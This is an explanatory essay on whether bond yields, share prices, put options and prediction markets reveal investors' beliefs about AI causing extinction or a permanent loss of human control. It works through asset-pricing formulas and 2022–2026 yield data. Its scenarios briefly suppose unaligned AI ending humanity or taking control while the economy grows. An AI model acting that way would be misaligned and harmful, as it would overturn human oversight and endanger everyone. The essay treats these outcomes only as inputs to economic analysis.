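# Whether market prices can tell us how dangerous AI is

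## How a market price comes to reflect a belief

A market price is the amount of money people will exchange now for a later payment. Because that payment depends on what happens in the meantime, economists have long read prices as forecasts. Some now use them to estimate catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who fear such an outcome should bet on a market fall, and that their failure to do so suggests they don't quite believe it. The science writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, answers that he mostly expects AI to enrich the economy, so the bet would lose, and that the bet would be pointless if AI killed everyone.

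### From bets to probabilities

The simplest price to interpret is that of a prediction contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, people could trade one on whether the Democrats would take the Senate. On 1 September Polymarket's *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* showed a 53% chance, or roughly 53 cents a contract. A trader who put the chance at 65% could pay 53 cents for something worth 65 cents on average by her own estimate. So she buys, which uses up the cheapest offers and makes the next contract slightly more expensive. Someone who puts the chance at 45% sells, because 53 cents is more than he thinks the contract is worth. The price settles where buyers want as many contracts as sellers will supply.

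Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out where that point lies. They gave each trader a standard kind of caution (log utility, under which a given percentage gain matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one). A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q will then want, at a price π,

y(q − π) / [π(1 − π)]

contracts, and a negative number means she sells. Set total demand to zero, and the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth.

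Suppose only two people trade. Ann has $1,000 and believes the chance is 80%, while Ben has $3,000 and believes it is 40%. At 60 cents, the plain average of their beliefs, Ann wants to buy about 833 contracts and Ben wants to sell 2,500, so the price drops. At 50 cents, Ann wants to buy 1,200 and Ben wants to sell 1,200, so the price settles there. Ben's opinion counts for three times as much as Ann's because he has three times the money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that this may be an advantage if people with a record of good judgement have become rich because of it.

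The economist Charles Manski had doubted that prices carry even this much meaning. In Manski (2004), *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, traders don't mind risk at all, so each stakes everything whenever the price differs from her belief. A price of 33 cents then requires twice as many sellers as buyers, because a buyer's dollar goes twice as far. It reveals that about a third of traders put the chance above 33%, and little about the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that real people hold something back, and that with ordinary caution and moderately scattered opinions the price usually lands within about a percentage point of the average belief. The gap is widest near zero and near $1. (Contracts on rare disasters trade near zero.)

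Average belief can be wrong. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two main exchanges for such contracts, with what then happened. Prices on political contracts were too close to 50 cents. A price of 70 cents a week before the result corresponded to a chance of about 83%. Prices on short-range weather contracts were too extreme. Trading costs also make prices a less exact measure of belief. One snapshot of Polymarket's *2026 Midterms* quoted the Democrats at 59.4 cents for the Senate and the Republicans at 41.4, a total of 100.8 cents for two contracts that together could pay at most a dollar.

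The Wolfers and Zitzewitz model assumes that an event affects traders' wealth only through their bets. This assumption matters more for AI than any of the distortions above, because it is a fair approximation for a Senate race but a poor one for a catastrophe.

### What stocks, bonds, shorts and puts pay

Most of the money in markets is in assets whose payoff doesn't depend on a single event. A share of stock pays dividends for as long as the company lasts and chooses to pay them, and its price reflects the present value of those future dividends. A government bond pays fixed interest and then returns the sum lent, called the principal. An inflation-linked bond adjusts the principal for changes in consumer prices. The American version, described in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, runs for 5, 10 or 30 years. It pays interest every six months at a fixed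 rate on the adjusted principal, and at maturity it returns the adjusted or original principal, whichever is larger.

TIPS are the most direct measure of the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A bond's price and its rate move in opposite directions. If a promise of one inflation-adjusted dollar in ten years costs 82 cents, the buyer earns about 2% a year. If the price drops to 78 cents, a new buyer earns about 2.5%.

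A short position gains when a price falls. The trader borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return. In an example from *An Introduction to Short Sales*, by the American securities regulator (the SEC), someone who shorts at $60 makes $20 if the price falls to $40 and loses $20 if it climbs to $80. The loss has no limit, because the price can keep rising. Waiting for the price to fall also costs money, because the short seller owes interest to the broker and any dividends to the lender.

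A put option caps the loss at what the buyer paid for it. It gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price, the strike, until a set date. The SEC's *An Introduction to Options* gives the example of a put with a $70 strike on a share trading at $72. The put costs $2.20 a share, or $220 for the usual contract of 100 shares. If two weeks later the share has dropped to $60 and the put trades at $10.20, the owner can sell the put for a profit of $800. If instead the share is at $75 on the final day, the owner loses only the $220. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that are "out of the money", with strikes well below today's price, while keeping the rest of one's savings invested as usual. These puts are cheap and pay only if the share falls steeply before the contract expires.

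### Why a price mixes chance with the worth of money

One rule covers all of these assets. In the form that Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use to study bond markets, the price today is

V = E[M × Y]

Y is the payment, which varies across possible futures. M is the stochastic discount factor, the weight investors give today to a dollar received in a particular future. E is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. M is high in futures where people are poor and an extra dollar matters a lot, low where they are rich, and zero where money is useless.

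In a made-up numerical example of this effect, next year could go three ways, and a share makes a single payment at the end of the year.

| Future | Chance | M | Price today of $1 paid only in that future | What the share pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 80% | 0.95 | 76 cents | $100 |
| Slump | 10% | 1.80 | 18 cents | $40 |
| Boom | 10% | 0.30 | 3 cents | $200 |

The slump and the boom are equally likely, yet a dollar in the slump costs six times as much. Reading 18 cents as an 18% chance would be wrong by nearly a factor of two. With different values of M, the same 18 cents would fit a chance of 5% or 30%, because the price determines only the product of the probability and M. This hardly matters for the Senate contract, because a dollar is worth about the same to most traders whichever party wins.

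A bond that pays $1 in every future costs 97 cents, the sum of the three prices, so the real interest rate is about 3%. The share costs 76 + 7.20 + 6 = $89.20. If ten percentage points of probability move from the ordinary year to the boom, the share's average payment rises from $104 to $114, but its price falls to $85.70 because the extra money arrives when people value it least. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who set out the interest-rate argument about AI in 2023, argue more generally that AI that goes well could lower share prices by raising the rate at which investors discount the future. A share price can move because M has changed or because expected dividends have, and the price alone doesn't show which. Andrews and Farboodi study government bonds for a similar reason.

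### The efficient market hypothesis

So far the argument has taken traders' beliefs as given. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices also already reflect the information available to traders. Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for this idea in 1945, arguing that prices pool scattered knowledge better than any central planner could.

Market prices are usually said to reflect beliefs because investors can profit by acting on what they believe. A fund with good reason to think a bond is overpriced sells it, which pushes the price toward the right level, and the fund gains when other investors come to agree. Funds that do this well attract more capital and move prices more, while funds that do it badly shrink. Chow and colleagues estimate that if long-term real rates are far from what the prospect of transformative AI warrants (AI that changes the economy or human prospects as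 much as the industrial revolution did), about $1 trillion in profit is available in the US Treasury market alone. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) makes the simpler argument that investors risk money on their convictions and commentators mostly don't.

A market price can reflect a belief only if somebody has studied the question and controls enough capital to move the price. There must also be a trade that pays them if they are right, while they can still spend the proceeds. Election betting meets these conditions fairly well, and its record is decent but imperfect. On Election Day, Kalshi's traders gave the Democrats a 73% chance of winning the Senate (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*), and the Democrats won it. In October, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had given about an 80% chance to the candidate who lost Brazil's presidential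 runoff. *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis which found that the markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the midterm race, and pulled ahead only near the end, as the polls went stale. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a price that incorporates the polls should do about as well as the polls, and can beat them only where traders know something more.

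Heavy trading doesn't guarantee an accurate price. An analysis of several thousand contracts in Asterisk (2026) found that more trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that ran for 90 days or longer. One explanation in the analysis is that popular questions draw casual bettors first, and experts take time to arrive.

### Three kinds of bad outcome

Catastrophic AI risk covers events that the pricing rule treats quite differently, and much of the argument over markets goes wrong by conflating them. To show the difference in the made-up example, we can add a put on the share with a $60 strike, which pays $20 in the slump and nothing in the ordinary year or the boom. We can then move ten percentage points of probability from the ordinary year to something else.

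| Where the ten points go | Real interest rate | Share price | Put price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (starting point) | 3.1% | $89.20 | $3.60 |
| Sudden extinction | 14.3% | $79.70 | $3.60 |
| A slump that people survive | −5.2% | $86.90 | $7.20 |
| A boom | 10.5% | $85.70 | $3.60 |

Andrews and Farboodi point out that sudden extinction sets M to zero, because human investors place no value on payments that arrive after they are gone. The risk of extinction therefore doesn't change the price of the put, and a contract that paid out on extinction would be worthless to its holder. The risk affects markets only indirectly, because people who see less chance of using their savings save less, which raises interest rates.

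In a catastrophe that people survive, such as a pandemic or a wrecked power grid, assets still pay something and people value extra money more. Safe bonds become more valuable, so the real interest rate falls, whereas extinction risk raises it. Put options also gain value. Chow and colleagues accept this and limit their claim about high rates to extinction and rapid growth. A survivable catastrophe can also precede extinction. Cowen holds that many of the worst scenarios pass through stages of visible disaster, when the owner of a put could sell at a profit well before the end. A scenario without such stages belongs in the extinction row.

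Permanent loss of human control while the economy keeps growing is the hardest of the three to see in a price. Companies go on earning, perhaps faster than before, and shareholders go on collecting, at least for a time. To the bond, the share and the put, this future is the boom in the last row. No payment in the example depends on who is in charge. (If the AI systems stopped honouring human property, M would drop to zero for human owners, and the case would turn into the extinction row even with everybody alive.)

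In the last row, expecting either extinction or a boom pushes the real interest rate up, so a high rate wouldn't show which of the two people expect. A low rate suggests that they don't confidently expect either.

### Levels, changes and belief

*Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the Senate contract implied a 53% chance for the Democrats on 1 September and 72% on Polymarket by 1 November. Reading the 72% as a probability requires knowing about fees, the traders' biases and M. Distortions that stay constant largely drop out of the 19-point rise, so the rise is better evidence that traders learned something good for the Democrats than the 72% is of the Democrats' true chances.

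Andrews and Farboodi rely on this when they compare bond prices shortly before and shortly after the release of a new AI model. Over a short window, the change in price is approximately the change in what investors expect M × Y to be. Other news comes out in the same window, so they average over 30 release dates. A price change doesn't show whether the price was accurate to begin with. Prices may move by a reasonable amount after every piece of news and still be far from the truth. If a price doesn't move after an alarming event, traders may have already allowed for it.

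To get from an observed price to a belief about danger takes one more rule, due to Thomas Bayes:

odds of high danger after seeing the price = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a price is how many times more probable that price would be if the danger were high than if it were low. If the ratio is one, the price is no evidence either way, however much money investors have staked on it. For example, a low price for put options has a ratio close to one if the feared event is sudden extinction. If the feared event is a disaster that people would survive, the ratio depends on whether anyone with money has looked into the danger.

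## The case that calm markets are evidence against the danger

In 2023 Tyler Cowen argued that AI doom doesn't appear in risk premiums or other market variables, although investors have their own money at stake. A risk premium is the extra return people demand for holding an asset that does badly in bad times. Shares carry one because they tend to fall when their owners are losing jobs and businesses. If investors thought AI might wreck the economy within a few years, they would want a bigger premium, and shares would be cheap. They would also bid up put options and anything else that keeps its value in a crisis.

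Investors don't have to understand AI for this argument to work. They only have to listen to people who do, and those people weren't hiding their opinions. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would end in human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Anyone could read that for nothing. An investor who believed it, and who saw that prices took no account of it, had a reason to trade, and so did every competitor who had read the same survey. (Cowen's later challenge to pessimists to buy puts themselves rests on the same reasoning.)

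The prospect of sudden extinction doesn't affect the price of a put option, so a calm options market is hardly any evidence against it. A calm market does count against a slump caused by AI, or a catastrophe that builds up in visible stages. The real interest rate is a better indicator of fear of extinction.

### Why riches and ruin both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where AI risk is often discussed. They consider two outcomes. In one, aligned AI, which acts in line with human values, makes the economy grow by at least 30% a year. In the other, unaligned AI pursues other goals and causes human extinction. Neither definition covers a future in which humans permanently lose control but the economy keeps growing.

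People have little reason to save this year if they expect to be rich next year, and even less if they expect to be dead. In both cases they lend less and want to borrow more, which pushes up interest rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compares this to the price of apples rising when the supply shrinks.

The formula for this intuition starts from the point at which a person is indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people who already consume more. If consumption is c, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^−σ, where σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. With σ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much value from an extra dollar.

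A lender gives up one dollar today and gets back 1 + r next year. She is impatient, so she divides next year's benefit by 1 + ρ. There is a chance δ that humanity won't exist by then, so she multiplies by 1 − δ. She also expects her consumption to have grown by a proportion g, which makes each dollar worth only (1 + g)^−σ times as much to her. She is indifferent when

(1 + r) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^−σ / (1 + ρ) = 1

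If the interest rate is below the level that solves this equation, she would rather spend than lend, and so would everyone like her, until borrowers offer more. For small numbers the solution is very nearly

r = ρ + δ + σg

This is the pricing rule V = E[M × Y] applied to a safe bond. Everything that multiplies 1 + r in the longer equation is the average value of M, the stochastic discount factor, and M is zero in any future where extinction occurs. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in ρ. Writing it separately as δ makes it easier to see that danger and growth both add to the rate.

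In their example, σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. With growth of 2% and no danger, the real rate is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3%. If everyone became certain that growth would be 30%, the rate would be 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%.

If growth is again 2% and the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, the rate is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4%, only one percentage point higher than before. But that yearly chance adds up to a 26% chance of extinction within thirty years. Investors could believe this, which most people would find terrifying, and the interest rate would still look ordinary.

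### How large the effect should be

Nobody is certain of 30% growth, and uncertainty shrinks the effect of growth more than one might guess. Consider a bond that makes a single payment in ten years, with σ and ρ as before and 2% growth in the normal case. Averaging M over the possible futures gives these rates:

| What investors believe about the next ten years | 10-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3.0% |
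| 10% chance of 30% growth throughout | 4.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction | 4.1% |
| 50% chance of 30% growth throughout | 9.5% |
| 50% chance of extinction | 10.4% |

A 50% chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate from 3% to less than 10%, while certainty would raise it to 31%. After ten years of 30% annual growth, people are almost fourteen times as rich, so an extra dollar is worth about a fourteenth as much to them as it is today. Investors therefore price the bond almost entirely on the futures without explosive growth.

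A bondholder would see little difference between a dollar that is worthless after extinction and one worth a fourteenth of its current value in a golden age. If interest rates were 4%, an economist looking only at the bond market therefore couldn't tell whether people expected a one-in-ten chance of extinction or the same chance of a golden age.

Chow and colleagues built a fuller model with the same property. They took yearly chances of transformative AI from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, rising from 2% to 4% over thirty years. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI, once developed, would be unaligned and end the world, and otherwise 30% growth. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, against 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. Raising the chance of misalignment from zero to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The expected date of arrival matters far more:

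| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in today's 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. That is lower than the model predicts for a world without transformative AI, so the model gets the level wrong, as its builders admit. They rely instead on how much it predicts rates would rise if markets expected transformative AI. A rise of 13 points, or even 6.5, is so far outside the historical record that they conclude markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. They claim less about longer horizons. The model predicts that a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise rates by half a point, and real rates moved four times that much in 2022 alone.

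Investors who expect no transformative AI for decades also expect no extinction from it in that time, so low interest rates are evidence against near-term danger. But they don't indicate how dangerous the technology would be once it arrived. The bond market of 2022 was consistent with the view that transformative AI is forty years away and almost certain to kill everyone.

Chow and colleagues argue that either markets are right and transformative AI is probably a long way off, or markets are wrong and investors could make a great deal of money, which they estimate at $1 trillion. Privately held US Treasury bonds were worth about $17 trillion, and their value falls by about 4% for each percentage point that rates rise. A three-point rise would therefore reduce their value by about $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for slightly more than half of that loss, so the total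 would be at least $1 trillion even if only long rates moved.

A reader who commented on the post doubted that traders had assigned any probability to transformative AI, in which case prices couldn't reflect one. Another reader answered that it hardly matters whether traders have judged the chance to be low or never considered it. If transformative AI is coming soon, they are missing a chance to profit either way, and people search hard for such chances. This reply applies the efficient market hypothesis without qualification, and it depends on somebody being able to profit from correcting interest rates, which critics dispute.

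The post also gives examples of market prices reflecting information that officials hadn't announced. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, stock prices seem to have pointed to the responsible firm before any definitive information was public. In 1954, following news of hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in companies mining what the post calls other radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian inferred from this that lithium was the bomb's secret ingredient. In both cases traders had to choose from a short list of companies and could profit within months. Pricing an unprecedented event decades away is much harder, so I would not rely heavily on either example.

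### The evidence on growth and on early death

The formula predicts that real rates will be high when people expect growth. This is hard to test because most bonds aren't adjusted for inflation, and nobody observes the inflation that buyers expected. Chow and colleagues blame this problem for what Cowen calls his Third Law, "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". They use inflation-linked bonds instead, whose real rates can be observed directly, but the record is short. The American data start in 1999 and the British in 1985.

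The post plots the real rate in four countries (the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada) against economic growth over the following ten years, and higher rates preceded faster growth. Interest rates and growth, both before adjusting for inflation, show a similar pattern across 39 countries since 1954. The post acknowledges three weaknesses: the ten-year periods overlap, the four economies rise and fall together, and a correlation doesn't show that expected growth caused the higher rates.

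A straight line through the inflation-linked data gives a forecast of 2.6% annual growth for the American rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% for the British rate of −0.2%. Extending the line through those two points gives a forecast of about 4% a year for a rate of 2.95%, which the 10-year American bond reached in December 2026. That would match the boom of the late 1990s and fall far short of 30%. Chow and colleagues warn against taking the line seriously, and the data don't show that it stays straight at growth rates no country in the sample has had.

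The November 2023 paper has better evidence. Chow and colleagues compared changes in forecasters' long-term growth expectations with changes in real rates. They also looked at surges in patenting, to capture changes in growth expectations that interest rates hadn't caused. For countries without inflation-linked bonds, they estimated real rates by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary rates, which extended the data to 89 countries over thirty years. In all of these tests, higher expected growth went with higher real rates.

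Earlier studies often found a weak or negative link between real interest rates and growth. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the contrast to those studies' use of shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. Horizon matters because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy for a year or two, so high rates go with low growth over short periods. The 2026 version of the paper, now titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, still finds that medium-term rates across countries are positively linked to both expected growth and the growth that followed.

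That version also covers a way AI could lower rates. If AI makes people less sure what they will be able to consume, they may save more as a precaution. An office worker who thinks AI may either enrich her or take her job has a reason to save. Rates could therefore be low even if people expect some upheaval, though economists disagree about the size of this effect. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete to own a share of the automated economy, and one-year rates rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. But in a model in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), rates fall even as growth accelerates.

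The other half of the argument, that fear of extinction raises rates, has much less evidence behind it. Nobody has measured extinction risk over time to compare it with bond prices, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies that tried. They relied instead on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy there, people saved more and spent more on schooling. In another Malawian experiment, people who had underestimated how long they would live invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than carriers who learn later.

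These studies support the first step of the argument, that people who expect shorter lives provide less for the future. They don't show that interest rates change as a result, because a few thousand people saving less has no effect on a national bond market. They may also understate how much extinction risk would affect someone who believes in it, since a person who expects her children to outlive her can still save for them. But they may overstate the effect on investors, because a patient with a test result knows something definite about herself, while a fund manager who has read an alarming survey about AI may not change what he does.

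### Why share prices are ambiguous

Share prices get more attention than real interest rates, but they are harder to interpret as a sign of whether investors fear AI. Growth and danger both push the interest rate up, while they can push shares in opposite directions. As Halperin says in the Mercatus Center interview, stocks aren't worth much if everyone is dead. High prices for chipmakers, or for Google's parent Alphabet, show that investors hope to profit if AI goes well, but not that they have ruled out its going badly.

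Even hope has an uncertain effect. If dividends grow for ever at the same rate g as the economy, a standard formula makes a share worth next year's dividend divided by r − g. Substituting the expression for r gives

r − g = ρ + δ + (σ − 1)g

The smaller this number, the more valuable the share. Faster growth raises share prices if σ is below 1 but lowers them if σ is above 1, because investors then discount the future so much more heavily that this outweighs the faster growth in dividends. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1.

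If σ = 0.5 and ρ = 2%, investors who expect 2% growth and no danger produce a real rate of 2 + 0 + 1 = 3%, and pay 100 times next year's dividend for a share. If they come to expect 4% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the real rate rises to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5%. It still exceeds growth by one percentage point, so they still pay 100 times next year's dividend. Their serious new fear of extinction therefore doesn't show up in the price-dividend ratio, even though the real rate in the bond market has risen by two percentage points.

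Share prices would be an excellent gauge of the danger if σ were exactly 1, the value Chow and colleagues use in their baseline, because the growth term would vanish. With ρ = 1%, a yearly extinction risk of 1% would then cut the price from 100 times dividends to 50, and optimism about growth could not offset the fall. Relying on this would be rash, since a small error in σ, multiplied by 30% growth, is enough to swamp the effect of the risk. Chow and colleagues do not rule out that shares contain information, but they argue that inferring fear from share prices requires a firm view about the sizes of the competing effects, whereas for real interest rates the direction is enough.

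### Real yields since 2022

If markets were underestimating AI in 2022, rates should have risen as investors caught on, and they have. The table combines the figures in Chow and colleagues with later ones from Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* and *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), and Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

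| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | below −1% | below 0% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 27 February 2026 | 1.72% | 2.43% |
| Late 2026 | 2.95% (3 December) | 2.97% (20 August auction) |

The August auction produced the highest 30-year real yield in nearly 25 years. Most of the 30-year yield's rise since 2022 came before the end of February 2026, while nearly all of the 10-year yield's rise came after that.

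Accounts of the 2026 rise mostly attribute it to inflation and borrowing. Tipswatch blames the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with the growing borrowing needs of government and companies. Inflation can raise even a yield that excludes it, usually because investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond by raising short-term rates faster than prices are rising. An analysis by the economist Tom Lawler, reported in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), fits this explanation. In three models, expected short-term rates account for much of the year's increase in ordinary 10-year yields, and the inflation that investors demand compensation for has barely changed.

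The timing of the rise in real yields also fits an explanation based on inflation and interest-rate policy. The 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026) attributed that week's rise in yields to inflation data and comments from Federal Reserve officials who favoured higher rates.

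Some of the upward pressure on interest rates does come from AI, but it doesn't depend on investors forecasting great wealth or catastrophe. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and more demand for loans raises interest rates. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that this was probably happening already, and mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Buyers of those bonds need only believe that Meta will repay them. In September, The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) attributed a bond sell-off to heavy corporate borrowing and worry about inflation.

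Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors used to accept lower yields on Treasuries because they were safe and easy to sell, and that this premium has shrunk. If he is right, Treasury yields can rise even if nobody changes their view of growth or survival, and the gap between the formula's r and the yield on an actual bond has changed since 2022.

The longer trend is harder to explain. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate that the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, has risen about one percentage point since 2020. Its movements in the three days around each of 52 pieces of federal budget news add up to about a fifth of the rise. Neither AI news nor Federal Reserve meetings account for any of it, and they call the rise a puzzle.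 Their data stop in September 2025, before the surge of 2026, and a gradual change in views about AI might not show up on the days they chose.

Halperin doesn't think the rise in real yields is the correction that he and his co-authors said would follow if markets had been wrong. When he spoke, the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, which he called high for the past two decades but within historical norms. He attributed the increase since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He also concedes that 5% growth, about twice the recent American rate, would be hard to detect in interest rates. But he thinks rates do show that investors aren't confidently expecting something like 30% growth in the near future.

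Suppose AI caused the whole rise in the 10-year real yield between the end of 2022 and December 2026, and war, inflation and borrowing contributed nothing. In the simple ten-year model, investors would have raised the combined chance they assign to extinction or explosive growth within a decade by about 12 percentage points, which is a rough upper limit. The yield alone can't be used to determine how much of that increase belongs to each outcome.

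## The case that prices cannot register human extinction

The argument that calm markets are evidence against extinction risk assumes that investors who fear extinction can profit by trading on that fear. Critics object that nobody could collect those profits after extinction. They also doubt that investors who have studied AI have enough money to move prices, or any reason to try. The first objection holds only for sudden extinction, but a shortage of informed investors would make prices a poor guide even to disasters that most people survive.

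### A contract that never pays its owner

A prediction contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone within the next nine years is worthless to its owner, who would be dead by the time it paid. A trader should therefore pay nothing for it, whether they put the chance at 1% or 60%. In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson called this an "obvious problem" for markets meant to forecast the end of the world.

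The price needn't fall to zero, though, because somebody has to push it there. An exchange issues contracts in pairs, a "yes" and a "no", and takes a full dollar for each pair. If the "yes" trades at 10 cents, the buyer of a "no" puts up 90 cents, waits nine years and gets $1. Suppose the exchange pays no interest on stakes and safe bonds pay 4% a year. A dollar due in nine years is then worth

$1 / 1.04^9 ≈ $0.70

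So a "no" at 90 cents is a bad buy even for someone certain of winning, because it earns only 1.2% a year. It earns at least as much as the bond only when it costs 70 cents or less, which puts the "yes" at 30 cents or more. When the "yes" costs less than 30 cents, betting against extinction earns less than the bond, and people who expect extinction have no reason to bet on it. The "yes" price can therefore stay anywhere between 0 and 30 cents for years without reflecting a belief in either direction.

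The 30-cent ceiling doesn't depend on the danger either. A bond and a "no" contract both pay if humanity survives and are both useless if it doesn't, so a pessimist discounts both equally. A "yes" and a "no" together cost a dollar but are worth only 70 cents, so this market would never open if traders cared only about money.

The ceiling rises with the length of time the money is locked up. At 4% interest, it is about 4 cents for a one-year contract, 11 cents for three years and 54 cents for twenty. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates the discount for locked-up money from actual trading, and treats the price of any such contract as a discounted payoff rather than a pure probability.

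In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract similar to the imaginary one, on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, the price of "yes" soon settled at about 3 cents, within the range that can persist because betting against it ties up money. Driving it down to 1 cent would have required tying up more than $1 million until December for a return of about 1%. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that bettors staked about $3.3 million over the year and that the "no" side earned 5.5%.

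Buying "yes" may have been shrewd for some traders, who could hope to resell to "no" holders who later needed their cash for other bets. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* describes this happening in 2024, when contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky rose from about 0.3 cents in late October to 1.5 cents on election day. The price rose because traders wanted their money back to bet on closer races, not because her chances had improved. An extinction contract could quintuple in price for the same reason, so a change in its price is no safer to interpret than the price itself.

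An exchange can ease the lock-up problem by paying interest on stakes. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines this remedy for thin trading and inaccurate prices in contracts that end far in the future. The remedy is partial because the interest depends on a position's current value, so someone who pays $500 for contracts that drop to $250 earns interest on only $250. Still, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* cites a controlled experiment in which interest brought in more traders and made prices more accurate.

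But the same fix would give an extinction contract a price of zero. The table assumes that all traders agree on a 10% chance over nine years, and that a dollar is worth as much after a survivable disaster as without one.

| Event | "Yes" price if stakes earn nothing | "Yes" price if stakes earn 4% |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | anywhere from 0 to 30 cents | 0 |
| An AI disaster that people survive | anywhere from 7 to 37 cents | 10 cents |

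In the survivable case, a "yes" buyer expects 10 cents in nine years, which is worth 7 cents now. A "no" buyer expects 90 cents, worth 63 cents now, so she won't buy until "yes" costs at least 37 cents. Neither has a reason to trade while "yes" costs between 7 and 37 cents. Paying interest on the money they stake closes that gap, and the price settles at the true probability of 10%. In the extinction case, the same interest gives the "no" buyer a reason to keep selling "yes" contracts until their price falls toward zero, so the price reflects the danger less as the market works better.

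Extinction questions attract bets on Manifold, a site where people wager a play currency called mana. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argues that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, which lists a number of these markets, calls them polls weighted by mana. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* predicts that traders will lean towards "no", the only side that can pay out, while locked-up stakes discourage people from taking that side. Nobody has measured which of these opposing biases is larger. A poll of Manifold's users may be worth reading, but the betting adds little to it.

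Extinction risk can also distort the prices of contracts on ordinary events, as a toy model in *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* shows. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and there is a one-in-six chance that everyone dies and the event never happens. A trader who ignores futures in which she is dead divides 50% by the five-in-six chance of survival, so she will pay up to 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. The extra 10 cents comes from extinction risk, but to work out that risk from the price, an observer would need to know the true 50% from another source.

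### Paying the pessimist in advance

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan announced such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI may kill everyone (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030.

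Under the full terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the bet covers only one kind of extinction. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, even if AI has killed most people or taken permanent control. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

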